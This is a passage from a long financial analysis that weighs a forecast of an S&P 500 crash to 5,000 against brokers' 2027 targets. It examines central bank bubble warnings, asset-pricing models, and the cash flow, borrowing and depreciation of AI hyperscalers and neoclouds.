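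| Morgan Stanley | 8,700 | $420 | 20.7 | Nov 16 |

Morgan Stanley raised its target for US stocks from 8,000, according to *華爾街喊2027美股漲 目標價一次看* (陳, 2026). The bank cited steady profit growth, cheaper oil and wider use of AI, and called the market's fall a chance to buy. But the target is for twelve months ahead, so part of the increase reflects the later date. UBS's research team kept its year-end S&P 500 target at 8,900 and lowered its STOXX 600 target only from 760 to 750, according to *瑞银集团预计标普500指数到年底将达到8900点* (东方财富网, 2026).

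UBS's wealth-management arm became more cautious. In August it expected the index to reach 8,400 by the middle of 2027, but it later set a target of 8,200 for the end of that year. According to Ma, UBS says investors now want to know whether AI investment can support profits into 2028, the second year of Klement's window.

Most of the highest targets date from before the week ending November 20, when the sell-off was worst. RBC, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Citi published theirs afterwards, and none is above 8,300, though these banks may just be more cautious than the others. JPMorgan still believes the market underestimates AI, and that the boom may last longer now that investors have sold many of the AI shares they had bought with borrowed money. Bank of America worries about new share sales, fading profit margins and how long AI investment will last.

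Deutsche Bank is an exception, with a target of 9,000 that the press reported in late November. It expects profits to grow 19%, yet its credit team advises clients to hold less debt from chipmakers, neoclouds and data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026). The two views are compatible because a lender gets only the agreed interest if the boom continues but can lose most of the loan if it ends. An investor in the whole index shares in the gains and also owns hundreds of other companies.

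Some optimists also count on higher multiples, including Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat, who forecasts 8,900 in *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee): The case for P/E expansion* (2026). The average target does not depend on them. If profits grow 16% and investors pay the same multiple, the index rises 16%, almost all of the predicted gain. At the same multiple, the index would end 2027 near 7,860 if profits grew 7%, and near 6,610, close to the Capital Economics target, if profits fell 10%.

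Klement's target of 5,000 also looks harder to reach on the brokers' profit figures than on the rough estimate of $309 a share from May's data. At $420 a share, a level of 5,000 would be only 11.9 times profits. Even if profits came in 25% lower, at $315, the multiple would have to fall to 15.9.

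## The case that the risk is real but cannot be dated

The Bank of England and some economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) agree with Klement that a large fall in share prices is a serious risk, and with the optimists that prices may climb a long way first. They don't think anyone can know when the fall will come or how deep it will be.

### What the central banks have warned of

The Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the British financial system wrote in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the risk of a sharp correction in shares "remains high". One of the Bank's measures inverts the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio that Klement also uses, so a ratio of 41 means that shares earn 2.4% a year on their price. The Bank then subtracts the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds to find how much more shares offer than a safe investment. If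 those bonds yield 2%, shares offer only 0.4 percentage points more.

This gap had shrunk towards levels last seen in the dotcom bubble. It was also close to its lowest since 2007 when the Bank left out the 30 companies most affected by AI, so high prices are not confined to AI stocks. That helps Klement's case, because his target of 5,000 requires heavy losses among other companies too. The gap remained narrow when the Bank used profits forecast for three years ahead. The optimists call a forward multiple of 17.7 normal by past standards, but shares at that multiple are less attractive when bonds pay more.

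The Bank also looked at what could make a fall worse. Brokers' lending to hedge funds that invest in shares had grown by about 40% in a year, to a record. Leveraged funds, which use borrowing to double or triple an index's daily movement, had also grown quickly. If a leveraged fund has $100 of investors' money and holds $200 of shares, a 5% fall leaves it with $190 of shares and $90 of investors' money. To keep the same proportion, it must cut its holding to $180, so it sells $10 of shares into a falling market. Leveraged funds held about $200 billion in the United States, against $15 trillion in ordinary funds, so hedge funds' borrowing probably matters more. In both cases, the depth of a fall depends partly on forced selling, which valuation ratios do not measure.

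Bank staff analysed a hypothetical 45% fall in American shares over six quarters, deeper than the one Klement forecasts, to test how well Britain would cope. They gave no probability for such a fall.

Neither central bank had become more specific by November. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to repeated swings in those expectations and a higher risk of several weaknesses striking at once.

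The ECB raised the possibility of an AI bubble in November 2024 (investingLive, *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks*, 2024). The Bank of England warned of a "sharp market correction" in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction*, 2025) and repeated the warning that December (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). The table compares the S&P 500 at the time of each warning with its close of 7,297 on December 4, 2026, and with Klement's target. The July level is an estimate based on the Bank's remark that the index had risen about 10% since its December report.

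| Warning | S&P 500 at the time | Change by December 4, 2026 | Change if the index fell to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, November 2024 | 5,917 | +23% | −15% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | 6,754 | +8% | −26% |
| Bank of England, December 2025 | 6,829 | +7% | −27% |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | about 7,500 | −3% | −33% |

Investors who sold on any of the first three warnings had missed a gain, even after the November sell-off. If Klement is right about 5,000, all four warnings will look wise. But a warning without a date or a probability can hardly be wrong, and central banks have good reason to issue such warnings freely. Their job is to make sure the financial system can survive a crash, and a false alarm does them much less harm than failing to warn of a real one.

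### How prices could fall without a bubble

Five ECB economists, writing for themselves and not for the ECB, made a stronger claim on the bank's blog on August 17. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. If overconfident investors have pushed prices too high, prices will fall when that confidence fades. Prices may also fall even if investors have judged everything sensibly, because they will learn more about the technology. The economists add that the timing is "unknowable in advance" and that valuations could be much higher in the future, even after a correction.

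The rational version sounds odd at first, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) points out that, in the basic formula for valuing growing companies, more uncertainty about growth means a higher value. The formula divides next year's payment to shareholders by the return they require minus the growth rate. Take a share that will pay $1 next year, and investors who require 10% a year:

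- If the payment grows 2% a year, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.08 = $12.50.
- If it grows 5%, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = $20.
- If it grows 8%, the share is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = $50.

If the three growth rates are equally likely, a fair price is the average of the prices they imply, $27.50. If investors then learn that the true rate is 5%, the average they expected, the price drops 27%. It drops 55% if the rate is 2% and rises 82% if it is 8%. Investors who paid $27.50 made no mistake, but the price falls in two of the three cases because the possibility of 8% growth had raised it.

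The ECB economists rely mainly on a more elaborate theory by Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. Their model has a large old economy and a tiny new one, which uses a new technology. Investors do not know how much the technology would raise productivity if everyone used it, so they watch the new companies to find out. If the technology succeeds, events run as follows:

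1. At first, failure would hurt only the new companies. Investors can spread this risk by owning other shares, so they demand little extra return for bearing it.
2. Good results raise expected profits, and the new companies' shares climb.
3. The same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt almost every company at once, and owning other shares would no longer protect investors.
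4. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which means paying less for the same future profits. Eventually this effect outweighs the good news, and prices fall although the technology is succeeding.

Uncertainty raises the new companies' share prices if the economy does not adopt the technology, but it can sharply lower them if the economy does. In the formula for the logarithm of these companies' market-to-book ratio (their market value divided by the capital invested in them), the coefficient on uncertainty is ½ without adoption and ½(1 − 2γ) with it, where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so adoption changes the coefficient from +0.5 to −3.5.

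They simulated 50,000 histories, of which about 2% ended in a technological revolution. On the average path through those revolutions, the market-to-book ratio took five years to fall from its peak to its low. The fall took less than 2.6 years in a tenth of the revolutions and less than 1.7 years in a twentieth. The ratio fell by 2.9 on the average path, but by more than 7.8 in a twentieth of cases. Even an investor who knew that the model was correct and that the technology would succeed could not have used the model to work out the date or depth of the fall.

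The model supports the word "likely" less than the ECB post suggests. Pástor and Veronesi call these falls "unpredictable ex ante", meaning beforehand. The investor in their model always expects shares to earn a positive return. The rise and fall become visible only afterwards, when researchers pick out the technologies that succeeded. The ECB economists in effect assume that AI will be one of them. The share example partly supports their use of "likely", because a fall can be the most likely outcome even when the average outcome is no loss.

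### An objection to the theory

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using Pástor and Veronesi's code and found a more serious problem. In the simple version of the model, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, a little good news can shift the expected decision from rejecting the technology to adopting it, so the risk to the whole economy jumps and prices drop. When companies can adopt the technology whenever it suits them, the risk builds up gradually. Good news about profits outweighs that risk throughout, and share prices rise steadily.

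Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behave very similarly, but they showed only market-to-book ratios for the second. Gutierrez and Ready found that this ratio falls in the second version because the companies' capital grows faster than their share prices, so shareholders lose nothing. The result held for all sixteen combinations of reasonable settings they tried, and the crash returned only under settings they consider implausible.

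They also compared the theory with the dotcom crash. Under the theory, share prices should have fallen while profitability was still improving, but the two collapsed together. For AI companies, both were rising up to the end of 2025, when the data end. They conclude that if an AI bubble does burst, the spread of AI through the economy is unlikely to be the reason.

Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the original theory a little better. Analysts kept raising their profit forecasts while investors paid a lower multiple of those profits, and the S&P 500 fell in November. But a few weeks of data are very little evidence, and rising bond yields are a simpler explanation for the lower multiple.

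The objection removes one reason to expect a crash without a bubble. It does not affect the arithmetic of uncertain growth, which Gutierrez and Ready describe as a separate mechanism, or the possibility that investors are overconfident. There is still a case that the risk is serious, but the objection weakens the ECB economists' claim that a correction is likely even if prices are rational.

### The odds after a steep rise

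*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, uses data on US industries from 1926 to 2014 to give rough odds of a crash after a steep rise in share prices. The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. The researchers looked for industries whose shares had risen by at least 100% in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a fall of at least 40% within the next two years as a crash.

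They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 of them ended in a crash. The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from about 20% after a gain of 50% relative to the market to about half after 100% and about 80% after 150%. Yet Fama was partly right. Average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. When a crash did come, prices had first risen by about another 30% on average.

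Chip shares probably meet the study's definition of a run-up. The Bank of England noted in July that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, had gained 97% since the start of the year. The study therefore suggests a roughly 50% or higher chance that chip shares will fall 40% within two years. It cannot be used to estimate the chance of a 36% fall in the S&P 500, because that index gained only about 31% between the ECB's warning in November 2024 and early October 2026, far too little to meet the definition.

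Forty cases are also too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. If the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. Several came from the same booms, so the uncertainty is greater than that. The study's two-year window is also as long as the one Klement allows for the burst. Even the best research on the subject gives only the probability of a crash within two years, and doesn't predict one in a particular month or by a particular year-end.

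### How precise is a year-end target?

Strategists' record with year-end targets is poor. Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm, compared the median Wall Street forecast for each year from 2000 to 2020, made the previous December, with the actual result and found an average miss of about 13 percentage points. With the S&P 500 at 7,723, that is about 1,000 points in either direction. The misses can be far larger in crash years. Strategists began 2008 expecting gains, and the index lost 38%.

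The difference between one broker's target of 8,200 for the end of 2027 and another's of 8,700 means little when errors are this large. But the gap between Klement's 5,000 and the brokers' average of 8,591 is more than three times the typical miss, so the result may well show who was closer.

Klement's reported change of target from 8,300 to 5,000 in about three weeks also shows how imprecise a target can be. Nothing happened in those weeks that made American companies worth 40% less. More plausibly, he had two outcomes in mind, a boom that lasts through 2027 and one that ends before then, and changed his view of which was more likely. Suppose he put the chance of a crash at 45% in September and 55% in October. If he publishes the level for the more likely outcome, his target drops by 3,300 points, while the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, drops by only 330 points,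 from 6,815 to 6,485.

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a dramatic new target may reflect a small change of opinion. Clients would have learned much more from a range with probabilities than from either number.

### The cost of being early

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave the most famous early warning about the dotcom boom. In a speech on December 5, 1996, he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. He did not forecast a crash. Investors took his question as a warning, but the S&P 500 went on to double.

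| Date | Event | S&P 500 close | Change since the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 1996 | Greenspan's speech | 744 | |
| March 24, 2000 | Peak | 1,527 | +105% |
| October 9, 2002 | Low | 777 | +4% |

The index fell 49% from its peak to its October 2002 low, which was still 4% above its level on the day of the speech. Someone who sold that day and waited for the crash to end missed a doubling and had to buy back at a higher index level.

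This comparison slightly overstates the cost of selling. Cash earning 4% a year would have grown by about 26% over those six years, while dividends of 1.5% a year would have raised the shareholder's gain to only about 14%, so the seller was ahead at the low. But the seller had trailed badly for most of the period, and few fund managers would have kept their jobs or their clients long enough to be proved right.

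The deeper the eventual fall, the earlier an investor can sell and still buy back at a lower price. If the index eventually falls 36% from its peak, it must first rise 56% for the low to be no lower than today's level (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56), which takes about five years at 9% a year. Klement could therefore be wrong about 2027, and even about 2028, and his clients might still be able to buy back for less than they sold. If the fall is only 17%, as Capital Economics expects, a prior rise of 20% is enough to cancel it, which takes about two years. The cost of selling early thus depends on the depth of the fall, which is no easier to forecast than the date.

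### A use for a forecast with the wrong date

Klement can answer that his clients do not need the right date to benefit from his forecast. A fund manager can ask what a fall to 5,000 would do to the portfolio and fix the worst weaknesses while prices are still high. If a fund has borrowed as much as it has of its own money, a 36% fall in its shares would wipe out 72% of its own money, and its lenders might force it to sell near the bottom. Cutting the debt is sensible whether the fall comes in 2027 or 2031. It is also sensible for a pension fund to sell some of its shares if they hold all the money it must pay out within three years.

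The central banks reason similarly. Andersson and colleagues follow their remark about timing with advice to "prepare", and the Bank of England's 45% scenario has no date. In October, Klement advised making plans and waiting for a signal before selling. If the signal works, this avoids most of the cost that Greenspan's listeners would have incurred by selling at once.

Investors can prepare for a crash without Klement's date. Fund managers can already use the Bank of England's scenario to plan for a fall of that size, and the scenario will not be proved wrong if no crash comes by the end of 2027. A date adds urgency, which has some value because people put off preparations that have no deadline. But it also tempts investors into trades that pay only if the timing is right, such as Burry's put options.

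## Whether the largest AI spenders can keep paying

In October, Klement claimed that the hyperscalers had nearly used up their free cash flow and that debt was becoming expensive. The results these companies published over the next three weeks support the first claim for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not for Microsoft. The second claim fits smaller and weaker borrowers much better than it fits these four.

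### From surplus to deficit

In 2025 most of the hyperscalers could still pay for new data centres with their own cash. The table gives figures in billions of dollars from the companies' annual results. Microsoft's figures are for the year to June 2025 and Oracle's are for the year to May 2025. The companies define capex slightly differently.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Long-term debt at year-end |
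|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 46.5 |
| Amazon | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 65.6 |
| Microsoft | 136.2 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 40.2 |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 58.7 |
| Oracle | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 | 85.3 |

The five companies had almost $200 billion of free cash flow between them. By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest were spending more than they took in, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the results:

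| Company, July to September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Amazon has by far the largest deficit, even though its operations generated $168.3 billion in the year to September, 29% more than in the year before, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). Capex grew faster, so free cash flow over the same twelve months went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

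Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over after capex in the quarter. Suppliers delivered some of its computing capacity late, so its capex came to $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion or so. Had everything arrived on time, Microsoft would still have had a surplus of around $14 billion. Ehsan (2026) writes in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies can no longer cover their spending from operations. This is correct for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft combined, whose free cash flows add up to minus $26 billion, but wrong for Microsoft alone.

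Oracle ran short of cash before the others. In the quarter to November 2025, its operations generated about $2 billion in cash, while it spent $12 billion on capex. 王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six companies (these five and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. If that is right, the hyperscalers will depend on outside money throughout the period in which Klement expects the bubble to burst.

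### Alphabet's first negative quarters

Fortune reported that Google's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time in its history, referring to the second quarter of 2026, when Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion. Other outlets made narrower claims. TechSpot's *Google records its first negative free cash flow since going public* (2026) called it the first such quarter since the company's 2004 stock-market listing, and The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026) called it the first in "at least a decade". Even on the narrowest claim, this is a large change for a company known for having more cash than it could use.

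The deficit then grew. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the full-year shortfall. Alphabet's operations generated $127.1 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and it spent $132.0 billion on capex, which left it $4.8 billion short. Its plan implies another $63–73 billion of capex in the fourth quarter. If its operations generate about $52 billion that quarter, as they did in the fourth quarter of 2025, Alphabet will end 2026 roughly $15–25 billion short.

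Some of the third-quarter deficit should reverse. Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and it has to pay for them before customers do, so its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. It also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine in the quarter. Operating income, the profit from its businesses before interest, tax and investment gains, rose 30%. Alphabet is a healthy company that has chosen to spend more than it earns.

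Alphabet easily raised the money, selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, more than four times what it needed to cover the deficit. A year earlier it was buying back its own shares, so the share sale is a warning sign, though a milder one. Alphabet pays no interest on new shares, but they leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

### How much they will have to borrow

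Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of up to $713 billion of capex in 2026 now looks slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, and *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (AktienCheck, 2026) puts them at about $730 billion. These totals aren't strictly comparable with Bloomberg's estimate, which covers only data centres. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites.

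Bloomberg Intelligence also expected spending to more than double in 2026. The companies' own figures show slightly slower growth, with third-quarter capex up 84% from a year earlier by Fitzgerald's count.

The companies have mostly described their 2027 capex plans without giving figures. Amazon expects its capex to rise "significantly" (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for the group, well above the $1 trillion or more that Ma reported.

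Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined operating cash flow of $556 billion in the 2025 table. If it grew 15% a year, slower than Amazon's recent growth and slightly faster than Alphabet's, it would reach about $735 billion in 2027. That figure gives a rough basis for estimating how much they would need to borrow.

- If capex is $1 trillion, the four are $265 billion short.
- If capex is $1.3 trillion, they are $565 billion short.

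Dividends and share buybacks would add to the shortfall. Microsoft alone returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The companies can cover part of the shortfall from savings. Meta held $90.3 billion of cash and securities in June 2026, against long-term debt of $83.7 billion (Meta, 2026), but its debt had grown by $25 billion in six months and its savings by only $9 billion.

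### Can they afford the interest?

If the four companies borrowed $400 billion, near the middle of that range, at 6%, they would pay $24 billion a year in interest, or 4.3% of their combined operating cash flow in 2025. At 8% they would pay $32 billion, or 5.8%. The extra $8 billion is about 1% of what they plan to spend in 2026, so it is unlikely to stop them from building data centres.

Higher yields also mainly affect new borrowing. Most of the hyperscalers' existing bonds pay a fixed rate, so the interest on them stays the same until the companies have to refinance them.

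After three years of borrowing at this pace, the four companies would owe an extra $1.2 trillion and pay $72 billion a year in interest on it, or 13% of their 2025 operating cash flow. They could still pay it, but they would have far less cash to spare if cloud sales disappointed. Their long-term debt was only $211 billion at the end of 2025, so one year's borrowing of $400 billion would nearly triple it. Pension funds and insurers limit how much they lend to any one company, and those limits may restrict the four companies' borrowing before interest payments do.

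On this evidence, Klement is right that the hyperscalers now need to borrow, but he has not shown that debt is too expensive for them. He can still argue that higher rates make some data centres unprofitable, though whether they do depends on how long the equipment lasts.

### Depreciation

Depreciation is the yearly charge that results when a company spreads the cost of equipment over its expected working life. For $100 billion of servers:

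- over six years, the charge is $100 billion ÷ 6 = $16.7 billion a year;
- over three years, it is $100 billion ÷ 3 = $33.3 billion a year.

If the servers cost $100 billion and bring in $20 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs, the company reports a yearly profit of $3.3 billion when it spreads their cost over six years, or a yearly loss of $13.3 billion when it spreads it over three. The accounting period doesn't change the cash the servers bring in, which depends on how long they stay useful. Over six years they bring in $120 billion. If competitors' newer chips make them worthless after three years, they bring in $60 billion and the company loses $40 billion.

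Nobody yet knows how long AI chips will stay useful. The hyperscalers have assumed that most servers will last between five and six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. An older chip can still do less demanding work after a better one appears, which supports assuming a longer period. But it uses more electricity per calculation than a newer one, so it may stop being worth running before it breaks.

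Interest rates matter most here. A project that costs $100 billion and brings in $20 billion a year for six years returns about 5.5% a year. It makes money if the company borrows at 4% and loses money if it borrows at 6%. Higher rates may therefore stop a hyperscaler from building its least promising data centres, even though it could easily pay the interest on all of them. The number of such projects depends on demand for AI.

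The rising depreciation charges that Perkins warns about begin only when a data centre opens, because until then the building and its servers are not wearing out or earning anything. Many of these charges are still to come. Alphabet, for example, spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion in depreciation.

If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter indefinitely, its depreciation would eventually rise to the same amount, however long the equipment lasted, because each quarter's purchases would only replace what had worn out. That would add $43 billion a quarter to its depreciation, which is more than its current operating income of $40.6 billion. Alphabet's revenue would therefore have to grow a great deal just to keep its profits level. Revenue is growing so far, with Google Cloud's sales up 103% from a year earlier. The full charge would also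 take many years to arrive, because buildings last for decades.

Microsoft's charges will arrive sooner, because it now spends about 75% of its capex on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). That equipment can start earning quickly once installed, but Microsoft will have to replace it sooner than its longer-lived assets.

Depreciation threatens share prices more than solvency. Recording it uses no cash, so the hyperscalers could keep paying their bills even if their reported profits fell short of investors' expectations.

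### Hyperion and borrowing off the balance sheet

The debt figures above leave out some of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, is the best-known example. Meta announced the financing in October 2025, and it works as follows:

1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, set up a joint company to own the campus. The Blue Owl funds hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%.
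2. Meta put in the land and the construction already under way. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back.
3. Investors including the bond manager Pimco lent about $27 billion by buying bonds that pay 6.58% and run until 2049. Meta did not issue these bonds.
4. The joint company pays for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, while Meta manages the construction.
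5. Meta rents the finished campus. Its first lease lasts only four years, and it can choose to extend.
6. Meta also gave a guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must pay the joint company compensation, up to a limit.

Under accounting rules, Meta does not control the joint company, so it leaves the $27 billion off its balance sheet. When the lease starts, Meta records the rent it expects to owe, which for a four-year lease is far less than the cost of the campus. The guarantee appears mainly in the notes to the accounts.

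Bondholders would probably not have lent for 24 years against a four-year lease alone. They relied on the guarantee, and so on Meta's credit. But the 6.58% rate was about a percentage point more than Meta paid that month on its own 20-year bonds, or roughly $270 million a year on $27 billion. Meta was in effect paying the extra interest so that it could leave the lease early and keep some debt off its balance sheet.

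Meta can easily afford this one project, since the annual interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion and its operating cash flow was $115.8 billion in 2025. The larger concern is how many similar commitments the industry has made. A company records an ordinary lease as a liability only when the landlord hands over the building, so until then a lease on a data centre under construction appears only in a note to the accounts.

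Oracle reported $248 billion of such signed but unstarted leases in November 2025. Almost all were for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. The total was more than twice what Oracle owed in bonds and loans, but it did not appear on the balance sheet. Spread evenly over 17 years, the rent comes to $14.6 billion a year, compared with operating cash flow of $20.8 billion in the year to May 2025. Oracle can pay it only if customers rent the computing power from Oracle.

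### The weaker borrowers

Oracle is already in a tighter position than the other four, and expensive debt would hurt Oracle long before Microsoft. Oracle paid $3.6 billion of interest in the year to May 2025, or 17% of its operating cash flow, and its borrowing grew by about $15 billion in the following six months.

The neoclouds are weaker still. Some of their loans have reportedly carried rates as high as 15%. Compare the yearly cost of $10 billion of servers, paid for entirely with debt and used for six years:

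| | Hyperscaler at 6% | Neocloud at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $0.6bn | $1.5bn |
| Depreciation | $1.7bn | $1.7bn |
| Total | $2.3bn | $3.2bn |

The neocloud has to earn about 40% more from the same servers to break even. It sells much the same service as the hyperscalers, so it can charge that much extra only while computing power is scarce.

The neocloud also has little other income. If it owes five times the cash it generates each year before interest, a rate of 15% takes three-quarters of that cash. For the four giants, by contrast, the $400 billion of new debt in the earlier calculation is less than one year's operating cash flow. CoreWeave, a neocloud, reported operating income of $52 million and interest costs of $311 million in the third quarter of 2025. Rapid growth explains part of the gap, since CoreWeave was paying for equipment that had only just begun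 to earn revenue, but a company in that position needs lenders to keep lending.

CoreWeave's lenders partly rely on the hyperscalers. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a long contract with such a customer is good security for a loan. The contract makes default less likely while it lasts, but default becomes much more likely if the customer doesn't renew. Hyperscalers that want to save money may find it easiest to stop renting from neoclouds such as CoreWeave while they fill their own data centres, which would protect their own cash flow but reduce the neoclouds' revenue.

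Klement's point about costly debt therefore applies to companies at the edges of the AI trade, where Perkins also sees the most danger. Many defaults among them could frighten investors and leave half-finished data centres for sale, but these companies are a small part of the S&P 500. The index could fall to 5,000 only if the trouble reached the largest companies through lost orders or lost confidence.

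### How quickly could they cut?

The hyperscalers can also close their cash shortfalls by spending less. To bring free cash flow back to zero in the third quarter, Meta would have had to cut capex by 6%, Alphabet by 18% and Amazon by 44%. Meta and Alphabet would still have spent far more than a year earlier. Only Amazon would have had to cut a large part of its spending, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can afford that spending.

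Jassy's case depends on sales growth at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which he expects to exceed 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year would raise AWS's annual sales from $184 billion to about $360 billion. If AWS kept its current operating margin of 39%, its annual operating income would rise by about $68 billion before tax, more than the $42.4 billion that Amazon is short today. But Amazon is also promising a significant rise in capital spending, so the deficit could persist even if Jassy is right about sales.

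Cuts take time because much of the spending is already under contract. Companies have to order chips well in advance, pay builders for half-finished data centres, and pay rent on signed leases whether or not they install any servers. Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $75 billion a year and plans $100 billion of capex, $60 billion of it under contract. It can close the $25 billion gap by cancelling spending that isn't under contract. If its operating cash flow then drops to $55 billion, it is $5 billion short even after cancelling everything it can.

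The hyperscalers have also promised capacity to their own customers. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and AWS has $578 billion. These backlogs support future revenue, and optimists cite them as proof of demand. But they also limit how far Microsoft and Amazon can cut spending on data centres, because the companies can't collect most of that money without the capacity to supply the service.

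These limits would matter most in a sudden downturn. With a year's notice, a hyperscaler could let orders run out, delay new sites and temporarily leave finished buildings without chips. It could also borrow to cover the gap, as Alphabet has shown. A cash crisis at one of the four largest companies in 2027 is therefore unlikely, even if AI sales disappoint.

Shareholders may press the companies to cut spending sooner than lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on October 29, the day after it reported its second negative quarter, in their worst day since the company went public. Weak advertising sales and a lower net profit contributed to the fall, so capex was not the only cause. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported both rapid cloud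 growth and cash left over. Managers who receive much of their pay in shares have good reason to notice the difference, and they could slow spending while lenders are still willing to finance it.

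## Whether inflation and interest rates will bring prices down

Interest costs are unlikely to stop the largest AI spenders, but higher rates can lower share prices directly, because investors pay less for the same profits when safe bonds offer a better return. Klement told Reuters in October that the bull market might end sooner if bond yields and central banks' rates kept rising. The central banks will probably raise rates again in December, but bond yields are only slightly higher than in mid-September. Higher rates alone could cause a correction, but a fall to 5,000 would almost certainly need something else to go wrong.

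### Inflation and rates in early December

The European Central Bank raised its deposit rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 2.5%, on September 10. In *Monetary policy decisions* (2026), it said the conflict in the Middle East was still pushing up inflation. Six days later the Federal Reserve raised its rate by the same amount, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said inflation "is too high and has been for too long", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Fed officials' median forecast was a rate of 4.1% from the end of 2026 through 2027, which implies one more increase and then a long pause.

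The Fed and the ECB left rates unchanged in late October, and inflation then worsened. The Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption, rose 3.8% in the year to October, up from 3.6% in September and above the Fed's 2% target. Excluding food and energy, it rose 3.3%, the most in three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Eurozone inflation reached 4.0%, and traders saw a 94% chance of another ECB rate increase on December 17, according to MarketPulse's *Hawkish ECB minutes reinforce expectations of a December rate hike*.

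Oil prices explain part of this. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded at $95.33 a barrel on December 2 after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, then fell back to $91.63 two days later. Energy prices have made monthly inflation very uneven. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) shows US consumer prices rising 0.87% in March, falling 0.42% in June and rising 0.65% in September. But the rise in core inflation suggests inflation has spread beyond fuel.

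The yield on 10-year US government bonds, the usual benchmark for long-term borrowing, was 5.08% on December 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and 5.02% on December 4. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, had warned in September that the AI bubble could pop once this yield "decisively breaches" 5%, the top of its range since the dotcom era. But the yield was already 4.97% on September 11, according to Ma's *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (2026). Four trading days just above 5% are hardly a decisive breach, and most of the year's increase came before Klement published his forecast.

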